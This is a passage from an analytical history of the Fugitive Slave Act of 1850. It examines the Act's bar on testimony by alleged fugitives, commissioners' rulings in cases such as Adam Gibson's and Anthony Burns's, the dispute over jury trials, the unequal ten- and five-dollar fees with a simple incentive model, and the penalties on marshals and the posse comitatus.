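This problem arose at Adam Gibson's hearing in Philadelphia in December 1850. Gibson was a free man from New Jersey, according to *Waiting on the "Higher Law"* (LaRoche, 2023), a thesis on the city's fugitive hearings. The slave catcher George Alberti seized him, claiming he was Emery Rice, who had escaped from William Knight of Cecil County, Maryland. Antislavery activists sent for David Paul Brown, a prominent defence lawyer. Dickinson College's *Edward D. Ingraham (1793-1854)* recounts that Ingraham, the commissioner, waited a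 while, then announced that the law required him to proceed "in a summary manner".

One witness swore that Gibson's name was Emery Rice. Gibson was not allowed to testify otherwise, and Ingraham sent him to Maryland. At Elkton, Knight refused to take him, and Gibson returned to Philadelphia. An antislavery list of cases, reprinted in Access Genealogy's *Victims of the Fugitive Slave Law*, reports that Knight said Gibson was not the man. Drago's *Slave catchers all!* reports that Knight recognised Gibson but said "he was not his slave".

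Knight could immediately correct the hearing's mistake, but the Act let an agent make the claim without him present. Nothing in the Act brought Gibson back, either. According to the antislavery list, only the slaveholder's honesty saved Gibson from slavery for life. This seems right, since Ingraham's certificate had already given Knight the power to keep Gibson.

Gibson's case also shows why it is hard to estimate how often commissioners made such mistakes. This mistake became known because the claimant admitted it. If a claimant received the wrong person and kept quiet, the case would have looked like an ordinary rendition, so the known errors are a minimum.

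A written description from the home state could sometimes expose a mistake. Its writer could not adjust it to fit the prisoner, so a false claim was less likely than a true one to match it. Moses Johnson won his release in Chicago because he did not match the affidavit against him, which described a man "of copper color" about 5 feet 8 inches tall. Dickinson College quotes a Missouri newspaper's report that Johnson measured 5 feet 3½ inches and that Commissioner Meeker considered him black.

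This gave claimants a reason to keep their descriptions vague. Section 10 required only a description with "such convenient certainty as may be", and a description that fitted many men would rarely exclude the wrong one. Dana made a related complaint at Burns's hearing in 1854. The claimant, Charles Suttle of Virginia, relied on a court record and a witness from Richmond named William Brent. In Famous Trials' *Arguments in the Anthony Burns Trial*, Dana calls the record's description loose and suspects that the record was "nothing but Brent on paper". If he was right, the record added no independent support to Brent's testimony.

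### The ban on the alleged fugitive's testimony

Section 6 barred the alleged fugitive's testimony from evidence in any "trial or hearing under this act." This was less unusual in 1850 than it seems now. Most American courts still barred criminal defendants and the parties to civil cases from testifying, on the theory that people with a stake in the outcome would be tempted to lie.

But that general rule barred both parties in a civil case from testifying, whereas the Act barred only the alleged fugitive. Slaveholders could and did give sworn evidence for their own claims. Dickinson College lists a deposition that Jacob Grove of Maryland gave in New York in 1854 when he sought the return of Stephen Pembrook, and an affidavit that the Mississippi slaveholder C. A. Stovall swore in San Francisco to obtain a warrant for a man named Archy. Both men had at least as much reason to lie as an ordinary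 plaintiff.

The ban plainly kept alleged fugitives from testifying, but it left unclear whether other witnesses could repeat what those accused had said elsewhere.

In December 1850, John T. Smith of Russell County, Virginia, claimed Henry Long in New York. A witness for Smith began to describe a conversation with Long, and Long's lawyers objected. Commissioner Charles Hall ruled that "what the alleged slave said cannot be given in evidence". He allowed testimony about Long's acts if they showed his relation to Smith. On Hall's reading, the Act's ban on an alleged fugitive's testimony also protected Long, because it kept Smith from using Long's words against him.

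Edward Loring, the commissioner in Burns's case, ruled the other way. Brent described a conversation on the night of the arrest in which Burns had appeared to recognise Suttle as his master. Burns's lawyers argued that section 6 excluded this conversation. According to accounts of the hearing, Loring took "testimony" to mean evidence given as a witness, which did not include an admission made outside the courtroom, so he could hear it.

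That ruling probably decided the case. Brent swore he had seen Burns in Richmond on 20 March, while witnesses for the defence placed Burns in Boston earlier that month. Loring used Burns's own words to resolve the conflict over identity, and he ruled for Suttle. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Decision in the Trial of Anthony Burns* reprints his opinion. Dana wrote the decision he thought Loring should have given and published it in the *Boston Atlas*. In it, an imaginary commissioner rejects every constitutional objection to the Act but still frees Burns.

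Loring's reading fits the ordinary legal meaning of "testimony" better than Hall's does. It also fits a general rule of evidence that lets one party use the other's admissions. That rule does not normally let people introduce their own earlier statements in their favour, but they can take the stand and explain themselves if the court lets them testify. The ban on testimony by alleged fugitives removed that option. Under Loring's reading, an alleged fugitive's words could therefore help the claimant, but the alleged fugitive could not explain them or deny having said them.

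Such admissions were often poor evidence because the people who reported them tended to be the captors or the claimant's friends, and the alleged fugitive had usually just been seized. In 1851, reports circulated that Cassandra Harris of Christiana, Pennsylvania, had approached Ingraham in the street and asked him to send her back to slavery. The *Pennsylvania Freeman*, an antislavery newspaper, noted that she was already in custody. Harris told activists that the officers' violence and threats had terrified her into saying she wished to return, and Ingraham sent her back.

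Commissioner Richard McAllister of Harrisburg went further than Loring. In October 1851 he questioned four alleged fugitives during their hearing, using what an observer called "direct leading questions", which suggest their own answers. The antislavery lawyers in the room objected, and so defended the Act's ban on testimony from alleged fugitives against a commissioner who favoured claimants. McAllister answered that he was acting like a magistrate examining an accused criminal and had a right to get at the truth.

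The Act did not permit McAllister to question the four, although getting at the truth was a good reason to do so. His questioning also gave them little chance to tell their own story, since he chose the subjects and the wording. The Act set no penalty for breaking the ban and provided no appeal, so the lawyers could do nothing more after he overruled them.

Ingraham broke the same rule in 1854, apparently to the advantage of an alleged fugitive, Henry Massey. Massey had fled Kent Island, Maryland, at fourteen, when his owner's death put his family at risk of being separated and sold. Deputies arrested him in Harrisburg on 23 September and took him to Philadelphia on behalf of Franklin Bright. One of the deputies and a neighbour of Bright's claimed that Massey had confessed to owing Bright service.

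Bright's claim to Massey depended on a will, but Massey told his lawyers that there was a second will, which might have shown that he belonged to somebody else. In that case he would still have been a slave under Maryland law, but he would not have owed service to Bright, and Bright's claim would have failed. Bright's lawyer protested that this evidence came from "the fugitive", and that even if it were true, it did not answer Bright's case.

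The first objection stretched the ban a long way, because a will is not the testimony of the person who mentions it. Ingraham took an affidavit from Massey himself, which section 6 did forbid, and then adjourned the hearing, but on 4 October he ruled for Bright. The episode still shows the kind of fact the ban could keep from a commissioner, because Massey knew something about the claimant's papers that nobody else in Philadelphia had an interest in mentioning.

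### Lawyers, witnesses and time

Because alleged fugitives could not testify, they needed somebody else to speak for them. The Act had no provision on defence lawyers, defence witnesses or cross-examination, so it neither guaranteed nor barred them. Lee writes that the alleged fugitive had no right to cross-examine. This is true in the sense that no commissioner had to allow it, but the lawyer at Hamlet's hearing did question the witnesses.

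Claimants tended to read this silence as a prohibition. When John Freeman's lawyers asked for time in Indianapolis, the lawyer for Ellington, the claimant, replied that "the law don't contemplate a trial" and that Freeman had no right to offer evidence of his freedom. Wingert considers this reading "beyond dispute", but that seems too generous to Ellington. A commissioner had to "hear and determine" the case, and he could hardly find the proof satisfactory if he refused to learn what was wrong with it. The ban on testimony also covers only "such alleged fugitive", and a drafter who wanted to exclude every defence witness could easily have written a broader rule. Ellington's lawyer was right that the Act gave Freeman no enforceable right to a defence, but it doesn't follow that Commissioner William Sullivan broke the law by hearing one. Sullivan eventually released Freeman.

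Commissioners often allowed lawyers to appear, but on their own terms. In Springfield, Illinois, in 1857, Stephen Corneau reminded the defence that he recognised lawyers only "as an act of courtesy", which he could have withdrawn at any moment. The defence lawyers included William Herndon, Abraham Lincoln's law partner, and Corneau sent Herndon's client back to slavery.

Since lawyers could not call their clients to testify, they concentrated on the claimant's papers. They compared the descriptions in them with the person in the room, as at Johnson's hearing. They also demanded proof from the statute books that slavery was legal in the claimant's state, because a person could owe service as a slave only if some law allowed it. Ingraham found this so tiresome that he began collecting the statutes of southern states to dispose of the objection more quickly.

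The form of a document could matter too. In *Ex parte Garnet* (1850), Philadelphia's first hearing under the Act, Grier began by asking the claimant to prove his right to a certificate. The claimant's lawyer offered two wills, and the defence objected that they lacked the certification federal law required for records from another state. After three days of argument and testimony, Grier released Henry Garnet. The National Park Service connects the result with conflicting witness testimony. The form of the papers may also have mattered, since Garnet's lawyers objected to it from the start.

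Defence witnesses could be more effective than technical objections. Most slave states barred Black people from testifying against white people, but the Act did not. At Calvin Jones's hearing in Pittsburgh in May 1853, Black residents, including the abolitionist Martin Delany, swore that they had known Jones long before his supposed escape. Commissioner Jacob Sweitzer therefore had two accounts to compare, and he released Jones. Southern newspapers complained that the slaveholder had lost his constitutional rights and accused the witnesses of perjury, which they may have committed.

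Finding witnesses took time, and the Act also let the commissioner decide how much time to allow. In 1850, Ingraham would not wait long for Gibson's lawyer, because the law called for a summary hearing. In November 1852, however, he postponed George Bordley's hearing for several days so that the claimant could fetch another witness. Two months later, Charles Wesley told Ingraham that he was born free in New Jersey, and his lawyer asked for time to send for friends who could confirm it. Ingraham adjourned, though the *Pennsylvania Freeman* attributed the adjournment to Wesley's illness. On 1 February, Ingraham unexpectedly resumed the case and ruled for the claimant. He was evidently willing to delay a summary hearing when he saw a reason to.

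### The argument over juries

Northern senators wanted juries to decide disputed claims. According to Baker, William Seward of New York enraged several southern colleagues by proposing a jury trial for alleged fugitives. Daniel Webster of Massachusetts, who had angered many of his old supporters by promising to back Mason's bill with some amendments, offered a more cautious plan. Under the bill he introduced in the Senate in June 1850, an alleged fugitive could swear that he did not owe the service claimed, and the judge or commissioner would then have to summon twelve jurors to decide.

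Webster's bill would have given legal effect to the one statement that the final Act excluded, the alleged fugitive's own oath. He might not have fought hard for it. According to Civil War Encyclopedia's *History of the United States, v.1*, Webster would certainly have voted for Mason's bill without any changes. Antislavery critics thought he had introduced his own bill only for show. He left the Senate in July to become secretary of state, and in August William Dayton of New Jersey offered a similar jury amendment, which the Senate rejected.

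The dispute was partly constitutional. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars, and a claim to a person's lifelong labour was worth far more than that. Webster said that a fugitive claim was not such a suit, and that Congress could therefore provide a jury but did not have to. Horace Mann, an antislavery congressman from Massachusetts, answered that even if the text did not require a jury, the "spirit of the Constitution" did. He restated the point in a letter of 1 July 1850, reprinted in Civil War Notebook (2023).

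Defenders of Mason's bill relied on history, as Shaw later did when he upheld the use of commissioners. They pointed out that no framer in the early Congresses had asked for juries in 1793. But the 1793 Act did not ban testimony or make any record conclusive.

Southern senators relied more heavily on their fear that northern juries would block claims whatever the evidence. Simple arithmetic supports them, because juries had to be unanimous. If one eligible man in ten would never vote for a claimant, a randomly chosen jury of twelve would include at least one such man about 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^12). The fraction of such men was probably higher in a strongly antislavery district.

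This was a serious problem for anyone who accepted that the Constitution required the return of fugitives. Opponents of the bill mostly answered by pointing to what was at stake. The historian William Freehling, whom Lee quotes, summarises the northern protest as an objection to confining people and their descendants for life without a jury. Northern states gave Black people accused of crimes a jury, and it seemed perverse to deny one to a person who stood to lose more than most criminals.

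The other southern argument was that any trial belonged in the home state. Even if the Act had guaranteed a trial there, a person taken from Pittsburgh would have been tried far from the witnesses who could swear to their years of freedom in that city. The law in slave states generally presumed that a Black person was a slave, so the returned person would have had to prove otherwise while in the claimant's custody. Jones might well have lost in a southern court with the same facts on his side.

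Gibson's return is some evidence for the southern view, since the mistake was discovered in Maryland. But it was discovered because the claimant told the truth, and a jury trial would have been most valuable against a claimant who didn't.

The objection to juries, even if convincing, did not justify the rest of the Act's rules of evidence. A commissioner sitting alone could have listened to the alleged fugitive and questioned a home-state record without giving a hostile juror any power to block the claim. The drafters probably excluded this evidence because they distrusted northern commissioners as well as northern juries. Each additional kind of evidence would have given a commissioner another honest reason to find the proof unsatisfactory, but the drafters had no way to allow that without also giving an antislavery commissioner another excuse.

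## The ten-dollar and five-dollar fees

The rules of evidence still left a commissioner some freedom to find a claimant's proof unsatisfactory, but he earned half as much if he did. Under Section 8 of the Act, reprinted by Dickinson College, the claimant paid him "ten dollars in full for his services in each case" when he delivered a certificate of removal, and five dollars when he thought the proof did not justify one.

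Under Section 8, only the commissioner's fee depended on his ruling. Marshals, their deputies and court clerks received their usual fees for similar work. The people a commissioner appointed to make arrests earned five dollars for each person they brought in, plus whatever he considered reasonable for guarding, feeding and lodging the prisoner. The claimant owed them this money even if he lost.

The drafters knew how to write a fee that didn't depend on the result, since they wrote one for the men who made the arrests. The commissioner, who made the ruling, was the only official whose pay changed with it.

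### The paperwork defence

According to Lee, defenders of the Act said the larger fee covered the extra work of drafting and issuing a certificate. This was partly true. The certificate had to record the service owed and the escape, and authorize the claimant to use reasonable force, while a refusal required no document. A ruling for the claimant could also lead to more papers under section 9, such as those Gardiner drew up when Clare swore that he feared a rescue of James Hamlet.

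But much of the writing in a fugitive case came before the ruling. The commissioner had to take down and certify any testimony he heard, whichever way he later decided. A refusal did not mean a shorter case either. William Sullivan granted a nine-week adjournment before he released John Freeman, and section 8 allowed him five dollars for the case. Gardiner sent Hamlet to Baltimore after a few hours and could collect ten.

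Five dollars was also a lot for one document. A commissioner who refused a certificate received five dollars for the whole case, including the warrant, the hearing and the decision. If the extra five dollars for granting one paid only for writing it, Congress valued that task as highly as everything else the commissioner did. A deputy earned the same sum for finding and seizing a person who might fight back.

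Other federal fees were far lower. In February 1853 Congress passed a general fee statute that allowed court clerks fifteen cents per hundred words for drawing up a certificate, so a clerk would have earned 75 cents for a 500-word certificate. Even with a generous allowance for the papers under section 9, the extra work probably accounts for no more than a dollar or two of the gap between the ten-dollar and five-dollar fees.

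Wingert points out in *U.S. Commissioners in the Cartoon Literature of the 1850s* that the Civil Rights Act of 1866 copied much of the 1850 Act's wording, including a ten-dollar fee for commissioners. The 1866 Act left out the five-dollar alternative, so a commissioner earned ten dollars whatever he decided. This shows that the drafters of 1850 could have paid commissioners well without paying them more for one result. Congress's choice in 1866 was not a neutral judgment on the paperwork defence, though, because many of its members had hated the fugitive law.

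### The charge of bribery

Opponents called the difference a bribe that gave a supposedly impartial commissioner a financial interest in the case. Senator John Hale of New Hampshire told the Senate in April 1852 that the law had created a "board of official ten dollar judges". According to the historian Eric Foner, abolitionists complained that the Act had set the price of a northern conscience at five dollars.

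Criticism of the fee spread beyond cases about slavery. In late 1851 John Russell of New York went before Commissioner Charles Ingersoll in New Haven to claim three white apprentices who had run away from him. The Act covered anyone who owed "service or labor", and Ingersoll gave Russell a certificate of removal. Jane Grey Swisshelm, an antislavery writer in Pittsburgh, warned that the summary process and "the $5 premium to the Commissioner for decreeing the surrender" could now be used against her readers' own children.

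"Bribe" is not quite the right word, because a bribe is usually a secret and unlawful payment for a particular decision, whereas section 8 was public and applied to every claimant. But the critics' main complaint did not depend on the word, because a judge who earns more by ruling for one side has a stake in the case even if a statute sets the amount.

In a passage Lee quotes in a footnote, Freehling calls the doubled payment "as provocative a red herring as any American Congress ever included" in a bill. He seems to mean that it distracted people from worse provisions, since his account of the northern protest centres on the lack of a jury.

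If Congress had set the fee at ten dollars for either ruling, Hamlet still could not have testified, a section 10 record would still have been conclusive, and no court could have corrected the commissioner's mistakes. Removing any one of those rules would probably have helped more people than equalizing the fee. Freehling is persuasive that the fee mattered less than these rules, but it could still have changed some rulings.

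### When five dollars could change a ruling

A simple model shows which rulings these would be. Suppose a commissioner believes a claim has probability *p* of being true. Suppose also that he would pay *c* dollars to avoid sending the wrong person south, and the same amount to avoid releasing someone the law required him to return.

If he rules for the claimant, he earns ten dollars, but there is a chance of 1 − *p* that he has made a mistake that costs him *c*. If he releases the person, he earns five dollars and has a chance *p* of making a mistake. He does better by ruling for the claimant when

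*10 − (1 − p)c > 5 − pc*

which simplifies to

*p > 1/2 − 5/(2c)*

If the fees were equal, the commissioner would rule for the claimant whenever the claim seemed more likely true than false. The extra five dollars for ruling that way lowers this threshold by an amount that depends on *c*.

| What a mistake costs the commissioner (*c*) | Lowest probability at which he rules for the claimant |
|---|---|
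| $500 | 0.495 |
| $50 | 0.45 |
| $10 | 0.25 |
| $5 | 0 |

The difference in fees has the most influence on commissioners who care least about being right. A commissioner who would pay $500 to avoid a mistake hardly responds to it. One who would pay only $10 will send someone south even if he thinks the claim is almost three times as likely to be false as true. One who would pay only $5 will grant a certificate on any claim that has some chance of being true.

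In the model, both mistakes are equally bad, an assumption many people would reject. If a wrongful removal costs the commissioner *a* dollars and a wrongful release costs him *b*, his threshold is *a/(a + b)* with equal fees and *(a − 5)/(a + b)* under section 8.

Suppose he considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad, with *a* at $100 and *b* at $10. His threshold is then 0.91 with equal fees and 0.86 under section 8. In the earlier affidavit example, 90 of 100 claims were true and the papers all looked alike, so he would give every claim a 0.9 probability of being true. He would release all 100 people with equal fees but send all 100 south under section 8. These numbers are chosen to make the point, and with a slightly different threshold the fee would make no difference. But a small payment can have a large effect when the evidence makes every case look the same.

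The paperwork defence also fits this model. If the certificate took a dollar's worth of extra work, the real gap was four dollars, and the threshold at *c* = 10 would be 0.30 instead of 0.25. The gap would disappear only if the extra work was worth five dollars.

The model leaves out the commissioner's interest in future cases. Claimants could choose which commissioner to approach, so one who refused a claim could lose the fees from later ones. Richard McAllister of Harrisburg seems to have understood this. According to Wingert, critics accused him of secretly writing letters to Maryland newspapers to attract claimants. One letter, published in Baltimore, told southerners they need not hesitate to come to Harrisburg while he held office.

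If each ruling for a claimant brought in, on average, one more case worth ten dollars, the effective gap would be fifteen dollars. At *c* = 50, the threshold would then be 0.35, compared with 0.45 from the five-dollar gap alone. Equal fees would not have removed this incentive, because a commissioner paid the same for every case still gains by attracting more of them. Near the border, where claimants could choose among several commissioners, the hope of repeat business may have been a stronger motive than the extra five dollars.

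### The money at stake

Few commissioners could have made much money this way. Wingert counts 135 people whom federal authorities arrested under the Act between September 1850 and the end of 1860, of whom 107 were sent back to slavery. If a commissioner had ruled on every case and collected one fee per person, the total would be:

*(107 × $10) + (28 × $5) = $1,210*

The extra payments for ruling in the claimant's favour make up $535 of this.

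The true total was probably lower. Federal judges heard some of the cases and earned no fee under section 8. The section also paid commissioners by the "case", while Wingert counts people. In 1854 Commissioner John Pendery of Cincinnati sent nine men and women back to slavery in a single decision. If that was one case, his fee was ten dollars, not ninety. The section's wording suggests a single fee, because it paid for arrests by the "person".

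More than 300 people served as commissioners while the Act was in force, and Dickinson College finds that fewer than 40 presided over a fugitive case. $1,210 divided among 40 commissioners is about $30 each for the decade. McAllister, who sent back fifteen people, would have earned at most $150 from those rulings, which did little to offset the collapse of his private law practice.

These sums were minor for an established lawyer. Alexander Gardiner's other job as clerk of the circuit court paid up to $2,500 a year, so the extra five dollars in Hamlet's case was less than a day's pay at that rate. A ten-dollar fee was also a small part of what claimants spent, about 1 percent in each of two cases. A Kentucky slaveholder paid $750 in 1857 to recover John Weston from Indianapolis, and Moses Horner's claimant reportedly spent more than $1,100 in 1860.

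The fee evidently did not persuade many lawyers to take the job. James Bonham of Pennsylvania decided that the appointment "would pay for the trouble imposed," but he handled only one case before resigning to run for the state legislature. Some lawyers refused the post because of threats, which concerned them far more than the money.

This supports Freehling's view, but the total shows only that the Act made nobody rich, while the model concerns a single doubtful case. A commissioner with no strong feelings about the person before him could still earn five more dollars by deciding one way, however little he had earned over the previous year.

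### Why the remand rate cannot settle it

About 79 percent of the people in Wingert's count were sent back. That rate is consistent with almost any view of the fee's influence.

Nobody knows how many of the claims were true. If 79 percent were, commissioners who never made a mistake would have sent the same share of people south. If only 60 percent were true, at least 19 of every 100 people arrested were wrongly sent south. Even if commissioners sent far more people south than the true claims justified, that would not prove the fee was responsible, because the ban on the alleged fugitive's testimony could have had the same effect.

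Isolating the fee's effect would require comparing commissioners who had the extra five dollars at stake with similar commissioners who did not. Congress never created that second group, since Section 8 applied in every district and stayed the same until Congress repealed the Act in 1864. Salaried judges, whose pay did not depend on the ruling, are a poor comparison because they heard few cases and claimants decided which ones to bring to them.

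The claimants' choices also make the share of successful claims hard to interpret. Pursuing someone north was expensive, so a slaveholder with weak proof had good reason to stay at home. Honest commissioners might therefore have seen mostly strong claims and granted most of them. If commissioners were known to favour claimants, slaveholders with weaker proof would have been more willing to try. The share of successful claims could then have stayed about the same even though more rulings were wrong.

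Individual cases are not much more helpful. Sullivan, George Meeker and Jacob Sweitzer each gave up five dollars by releasing someone, which proves that the fee did not control every commissioner, but their decisions are weak evidence about the others. A commissioner who sent someone south in a doubtful case might have believed the witnesses, supported slavery or wanted the money, and he had no reason to record that he wanted the money.

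### Other officials who lived on fees

Payment by the case was ordinary in 1850. In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo describes how American governments long let officials earn their living from fees and rewards. Some prosecutors received a fee for each conviction, and some tax collectors kept a share of the evaded taxes they found. Legislatures replaced these arrangements with salaries over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

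Parrillo distinguishes fees for services that people want from bounties, which reward an official for imposing something on a person who does not want it. The commissioner's extra five dollars was both. The claimant wanted the certificate and paid for it, as he might have paid a clerk to record a deed, but the payment also rewarded the commissioner for imposing the certificate on the alleged fugitive.

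Parrillo also argues that bounties made people distrust officials and obey the law less willingly, and that this helped turn legislators against bounties. The reaction to section 8 fits his argument well. The fee brought commissioners little money, but it gave opponents a simple reason to call every ruling for a claimant corrupt, including rulings that followed the evidence. Because the law relied on northern cooperation, the charge of corruption may have hurt claimants more than the extra five dollars helped them.

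Commissioners were still paid by fee long after the Act was repealed. In 1878 the attorney general complained that he could not control the cost of nearly 2,000 of them, according to Lee, and in 1896 Congress put their successors on a uniform fee schedule.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court considered fees that depended on a judge's decision. The mayor of an Ohio village had tried Ed Tumey for possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs because he convicted Tumey, and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Such cases had earned him almost $700 in less than eight months, on top of his salary. The village also kept part of the fines.

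The Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a procedure denies due process if it offers a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side. Tumey did not have to prove that the mayor had given in to it. This standard avoids the difficulty with the remand rate, because a court can examine how a judge is paid without knowing how he would have ruled if he were paid differently.

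Taft allowed an exception for costs too small to matter. A defender of section 8 might have invoked this exception and added that a commissioner was paid whichever way he ruled, while the mayor was paid only for convictions. But the commissioner's extra five dollars was worth nearly as much as the mayor's twelve, because prices roughly doubled between 1850 and 1923. A stronger defence is that the commissioner heard far fewer cases and depended much less on the income.

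*Connally v. Georgia* (1977) weakens that defence. A Georgia justice of the peace, who had no salary, earned five dollars for each search warrant he issued and nothing for each he refused. He testified that he had issued some 10,000 arrest and search warrants in the previous few years and could not remember ever refusing one. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not the neutral magistrate the Constitution requires. The five-dollar difference was the same as a commissioner's, but it was worth far less because prices had risen about sevenfold since 1850.

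Both decisions applied the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states and dates from 1868. But the Fifth Amendment already required Congress to respect due process in 1850, so courts could have applied the same principle to section 8. Under the reasoning in these two cases, the fee would almost certainly have been unconstitutional. The commissioner also had more power than the Georgia justice, since a court could later exclude evidence from an unlawful search but could not undo a certificate of removal.

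## Compelling marshals and bystanders to help

Congress paid commissioners more for ruling one way than the other, but it controlled federal marshals mainly with penalties. The president appointed a marshal as the chief law officer of each federal court district, and deputies helped him serve court papers, make arrests and guard prisoners.

Southern senators doubted that northern marshals would do this work for slaveholders. Andrew Butler of South Carolina, whose 1848 proposal was one basis of the Act, feared they would be "reluctant", according to historian Gautham Rao's *The Federal Posse Comitatus Doctrine* (2008), a study of the government's power to make private citizens help enforce federal law.

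Under Section 5 of the Act, a marshal or deputy who refused a warrant, or who failed to "use all proper means diligently" to carry it out, owed a fine of $1,000. The amount was fixed, so a sympathetic judge could not reduce it, and the money went to the claimant.

The other penalty applied if a prisoner escaped after arrest, "whether with or without the assent of such marshal or his deputy". The marshal then owed the claimant the full value of the fugitive's labour in the state the fugitive had fled. The claimant could collect on the marshal's official bond, under which private sureties had promised to pay if the marshal did not.

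### Why fault did not matter

Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that a person must pay for a loss even if he did nothing wrong. By 1850, English and American courts had long made sheriffs pay when certain imprisoned debtors escaped, even if the sheriffs had been careful.

A marshal who disliked the Act could accept the warrant, make the arrest, and then let the prisoner escape by leaving one sleepy guard beside a weak door. If the claimant had to prove carelessness, the marshal would run little risk, because most of the people who could give evidence worked for him.

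Suppose a prisoner's labour is worth $800, the sum that New Yorkers raised to buy James Hamlet's freedom. The prisoner has a 5 percent chance of escaping from a careful marshal and a 50 percent chance of escaping from a careless one. Suppose also that a claimant can prove carelessness one time in ten. The marshal's average cost would be:

| Rule | Careful marshal | Careless marshal | Extra cost of carelessness |
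|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Section 5 | $40 | $400 | $360 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how section 5 made quiet negligence expensive for marshals. A marshal might accept a $40 risk to help a stranger escape, but would be less likely to accept a $360 one.

Strict liability alone would have given marshals a reason to avoid taking prisoners, since even a careful marshal would sometimes have to pay for an escape. But refusing a warrant carried a $1,000 fine, so a marshal who received one risked a heavy loss whether he refused it or accepted it and let the prisoner go.

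A marshal had more discretion before the arrest. Until then section 5 required only diligence, and a claimant would have struggled to prove that a marshal had searched too slowly. In January 1851 Patrick Riley, a deputy marshal in Boston, wrote to an impatient slaveholder that vigilance committees, local groups often led by Black activists that warned and protected fugitives, were "in and around the Court House daily". Wingert, who quotes the letter, calls Riley nervous, and he probably was. But a deputy who was in no hurry to make an arrest could have given the same explanation.

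### The journey south

A marshal's work could continue after the commissioner's ruling. Under section 9, a claimant who swore that he feared a rescue could require the arresting officer to take the prisoner back to the state he had fled, as happened in James Hamlet's case. The officer could hire as many helpers as he thought necessary, and the Treasury paid for the trip at the rates for transporting criminals.

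The officer could choose the size of the guard, but he had to go. Section 9 required only the affidavit and did not let anyone test the claimant's fear. Claimants had an incentive to sign one because it got them an armed escort at public expense. When Thomas Sims's claimant swore such an affidavit in Boston in April 1851, an antislavery newspaper was already calling it "the usual affidavit".

Some claimants had good grounds to fear a rescue. Dickinson College describes a hearing in Harrisburg in August 1851 at which Black residents gathered in force outside Commissioner Richard McAllister's office. Elizabeth O'Neill of Maryland swore that she feared a rescue, and McAllister, who used section 9 at least as often as any other commissioner, gave the prisoner to one of his armed deputies.

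Section 9 also prolonged a marshal's liability, because section 5 covered escapes "at any time in his custody". He would have to pay for an escape on the road, while the Treasury covered the expense of guards, so he had a strong incentive to hire more guards than the danger required.

In August 1850, Senator Thomas Pratt of Maryland proposed that the federal government compensate slaveholders for fugitives it failed to return, but the Senate rejected his plan. The plan would have protected slaveholders more broadly than Section 5, which compensated claimants only if a marshal arrested someone who then escaped. But marshals would have had less reason to prevent escapes if the Treasury bore the loss. The plan would also have turned a failed rendition into something like a federal purchase of a person's freedom, which most southern senators did not want.

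Pratt had identified a problem for slaveholders, though, because section 9 covered only the journey. Claimants still had to find the person, hire lawyers and wait through the hearing. In September 1850 a Virginia slaveholder spent $1,450 to recover two people in Harrisburg and sold them for $1,500. Mason himself conceded the following February that slaveholders could not use the law except "at the full cost of the slave".

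### No penalty for commissioners

The delays in the Craft case had shown that a commissioner could put off a claimant without being fined. This was a serious gap, because the penalty for marshals who refused a warrant applied only once someone had issued one.

Mason noticed the gap within months. In the same February 1851 debate, he denounced "the evasion and delays of the officers executing the law" and proposed that the president punish commissioners with "instantaneous dismissal" for "the least disposition to evade the law". The president could already dismiss marshals, but the circuit courts appointed commissioners. Wingert argues that Mason's plan would only have reduced the number of commissioners further. That seems right, since several commissioners resigned to avoid fugitive cases and would not have feared dismissal.

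The drafters may have had a principled reason to treat the two offices differently. A fine for refusing a certificate would have punished an official for how he decided a case and made the Act's hearings even harder to defend as fair. But that reason does not explain why they set no fine for refusing to issue a warrant or hear a claim at all.

The penalties may have deterred marshals from refusing claimants. Most of the officials Wingert describes turning claimants away were commissioners, whom the Act did not punish. But marshals also had fewer chances to refuse, because claimants usually needed a warrant from a commissioner first.

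### Deputies and the power of the county

Marshals could not have enforced the Act alone. The federal government had 26,274 civilian employees, about three-quarters of them in the postal system. Section 5 let commissioners appoint "any one or more suitable persons" to carry out their warrants anywhere in the state, so a claimant did not always need a marshal.

McAllister told Maryland's governor in a May 1851 letter that he had given the warrants to two men he chose himself, Solomon Snyder and John Sanders, after hearing from agents of Samuel Smith, a slaveholder in Emmitsburg. McAllister drew his men from Harrisburg's constables and slave catchers. In Philadelphia, Edward Ingraham used off-duty constables, firemen and George Alberti, who had seized Adam Gibson.

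The $1,000 fine and the liability for escapes applied only to marshals and their deputies, so people appointed by a commissioner risked less. They also needed less pressure, because they had chosen the work and earned a fee for each arrest.

If these officers were too few, they could summon "the bystanders, or posse comitatus of the proper county". The posse comitatus, Latin for "power of the county", was the private people whom an officer could order to help him. Marshals already had a general power to command assistance, and section 5 gave a similar power to commissioners and the people they appointed. The section also ordered "all good citizens" to "aid and assist in the prompt and efficient execution of this law" whenever an officer required them. According to Baker, Mason added the posse provision when he strengthened his bill against its critics.

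Americans knew this duty well. Sheriffs had few men of their own, so they called on neighbours to chase criminals and put down riots. The work was unpaid, and people who refused could be fined or imprisoned. *The Federal Posse Comitatus Doctrine* cites an 1816 manual for North Carolina officials that excused only clergymen and people who were "sick, lame, or impotent". Slave patrols in the South also relied on deputizing ordinary people.

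Rao writes in *The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878* (2026) that the posse was generally uncontroversial until Congress used it to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act. The main exception he gives is the South, where poorer white people sometimes resented having to protect rich men's human property. Abolitionists were furious that Congress had made catching slaves part of being a good citizen.

Earlier in the century, the jurist Edward Livingston wrote that people answered a sheriff's call because of "ties of property, of family, of love of country and of liberty". In other words, they usually wanted the sheriff to succeed. A northern farmer had none of these reasons to obey a federal officer who ordered him to help a stranger seize his neighbour.

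### Refusing to help

The Act set no penalty for a bystander who simply refused. Section 7 punished people who did something to defeat a claim:

| Who | Conduct | Penalty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal or deputy | Refuses a warrant or does not carry it out diligently | $1,000, paid to the claimant |
| Marshal | Loses a prisoner, with or without fault | Full value of the prisoner's labour, paid to the claimant |
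| Commissioner | Refuses to issue a warrant or hear a claim | None |
| Bystander | Refuses to help | None |
| Anyone | Knowingly obstructs an arrest, attempts a rescue, helps a fugitive escape, or hides one | Up to $1,000 and six months in prison, plus $1,000 to the claimant for each person lost |

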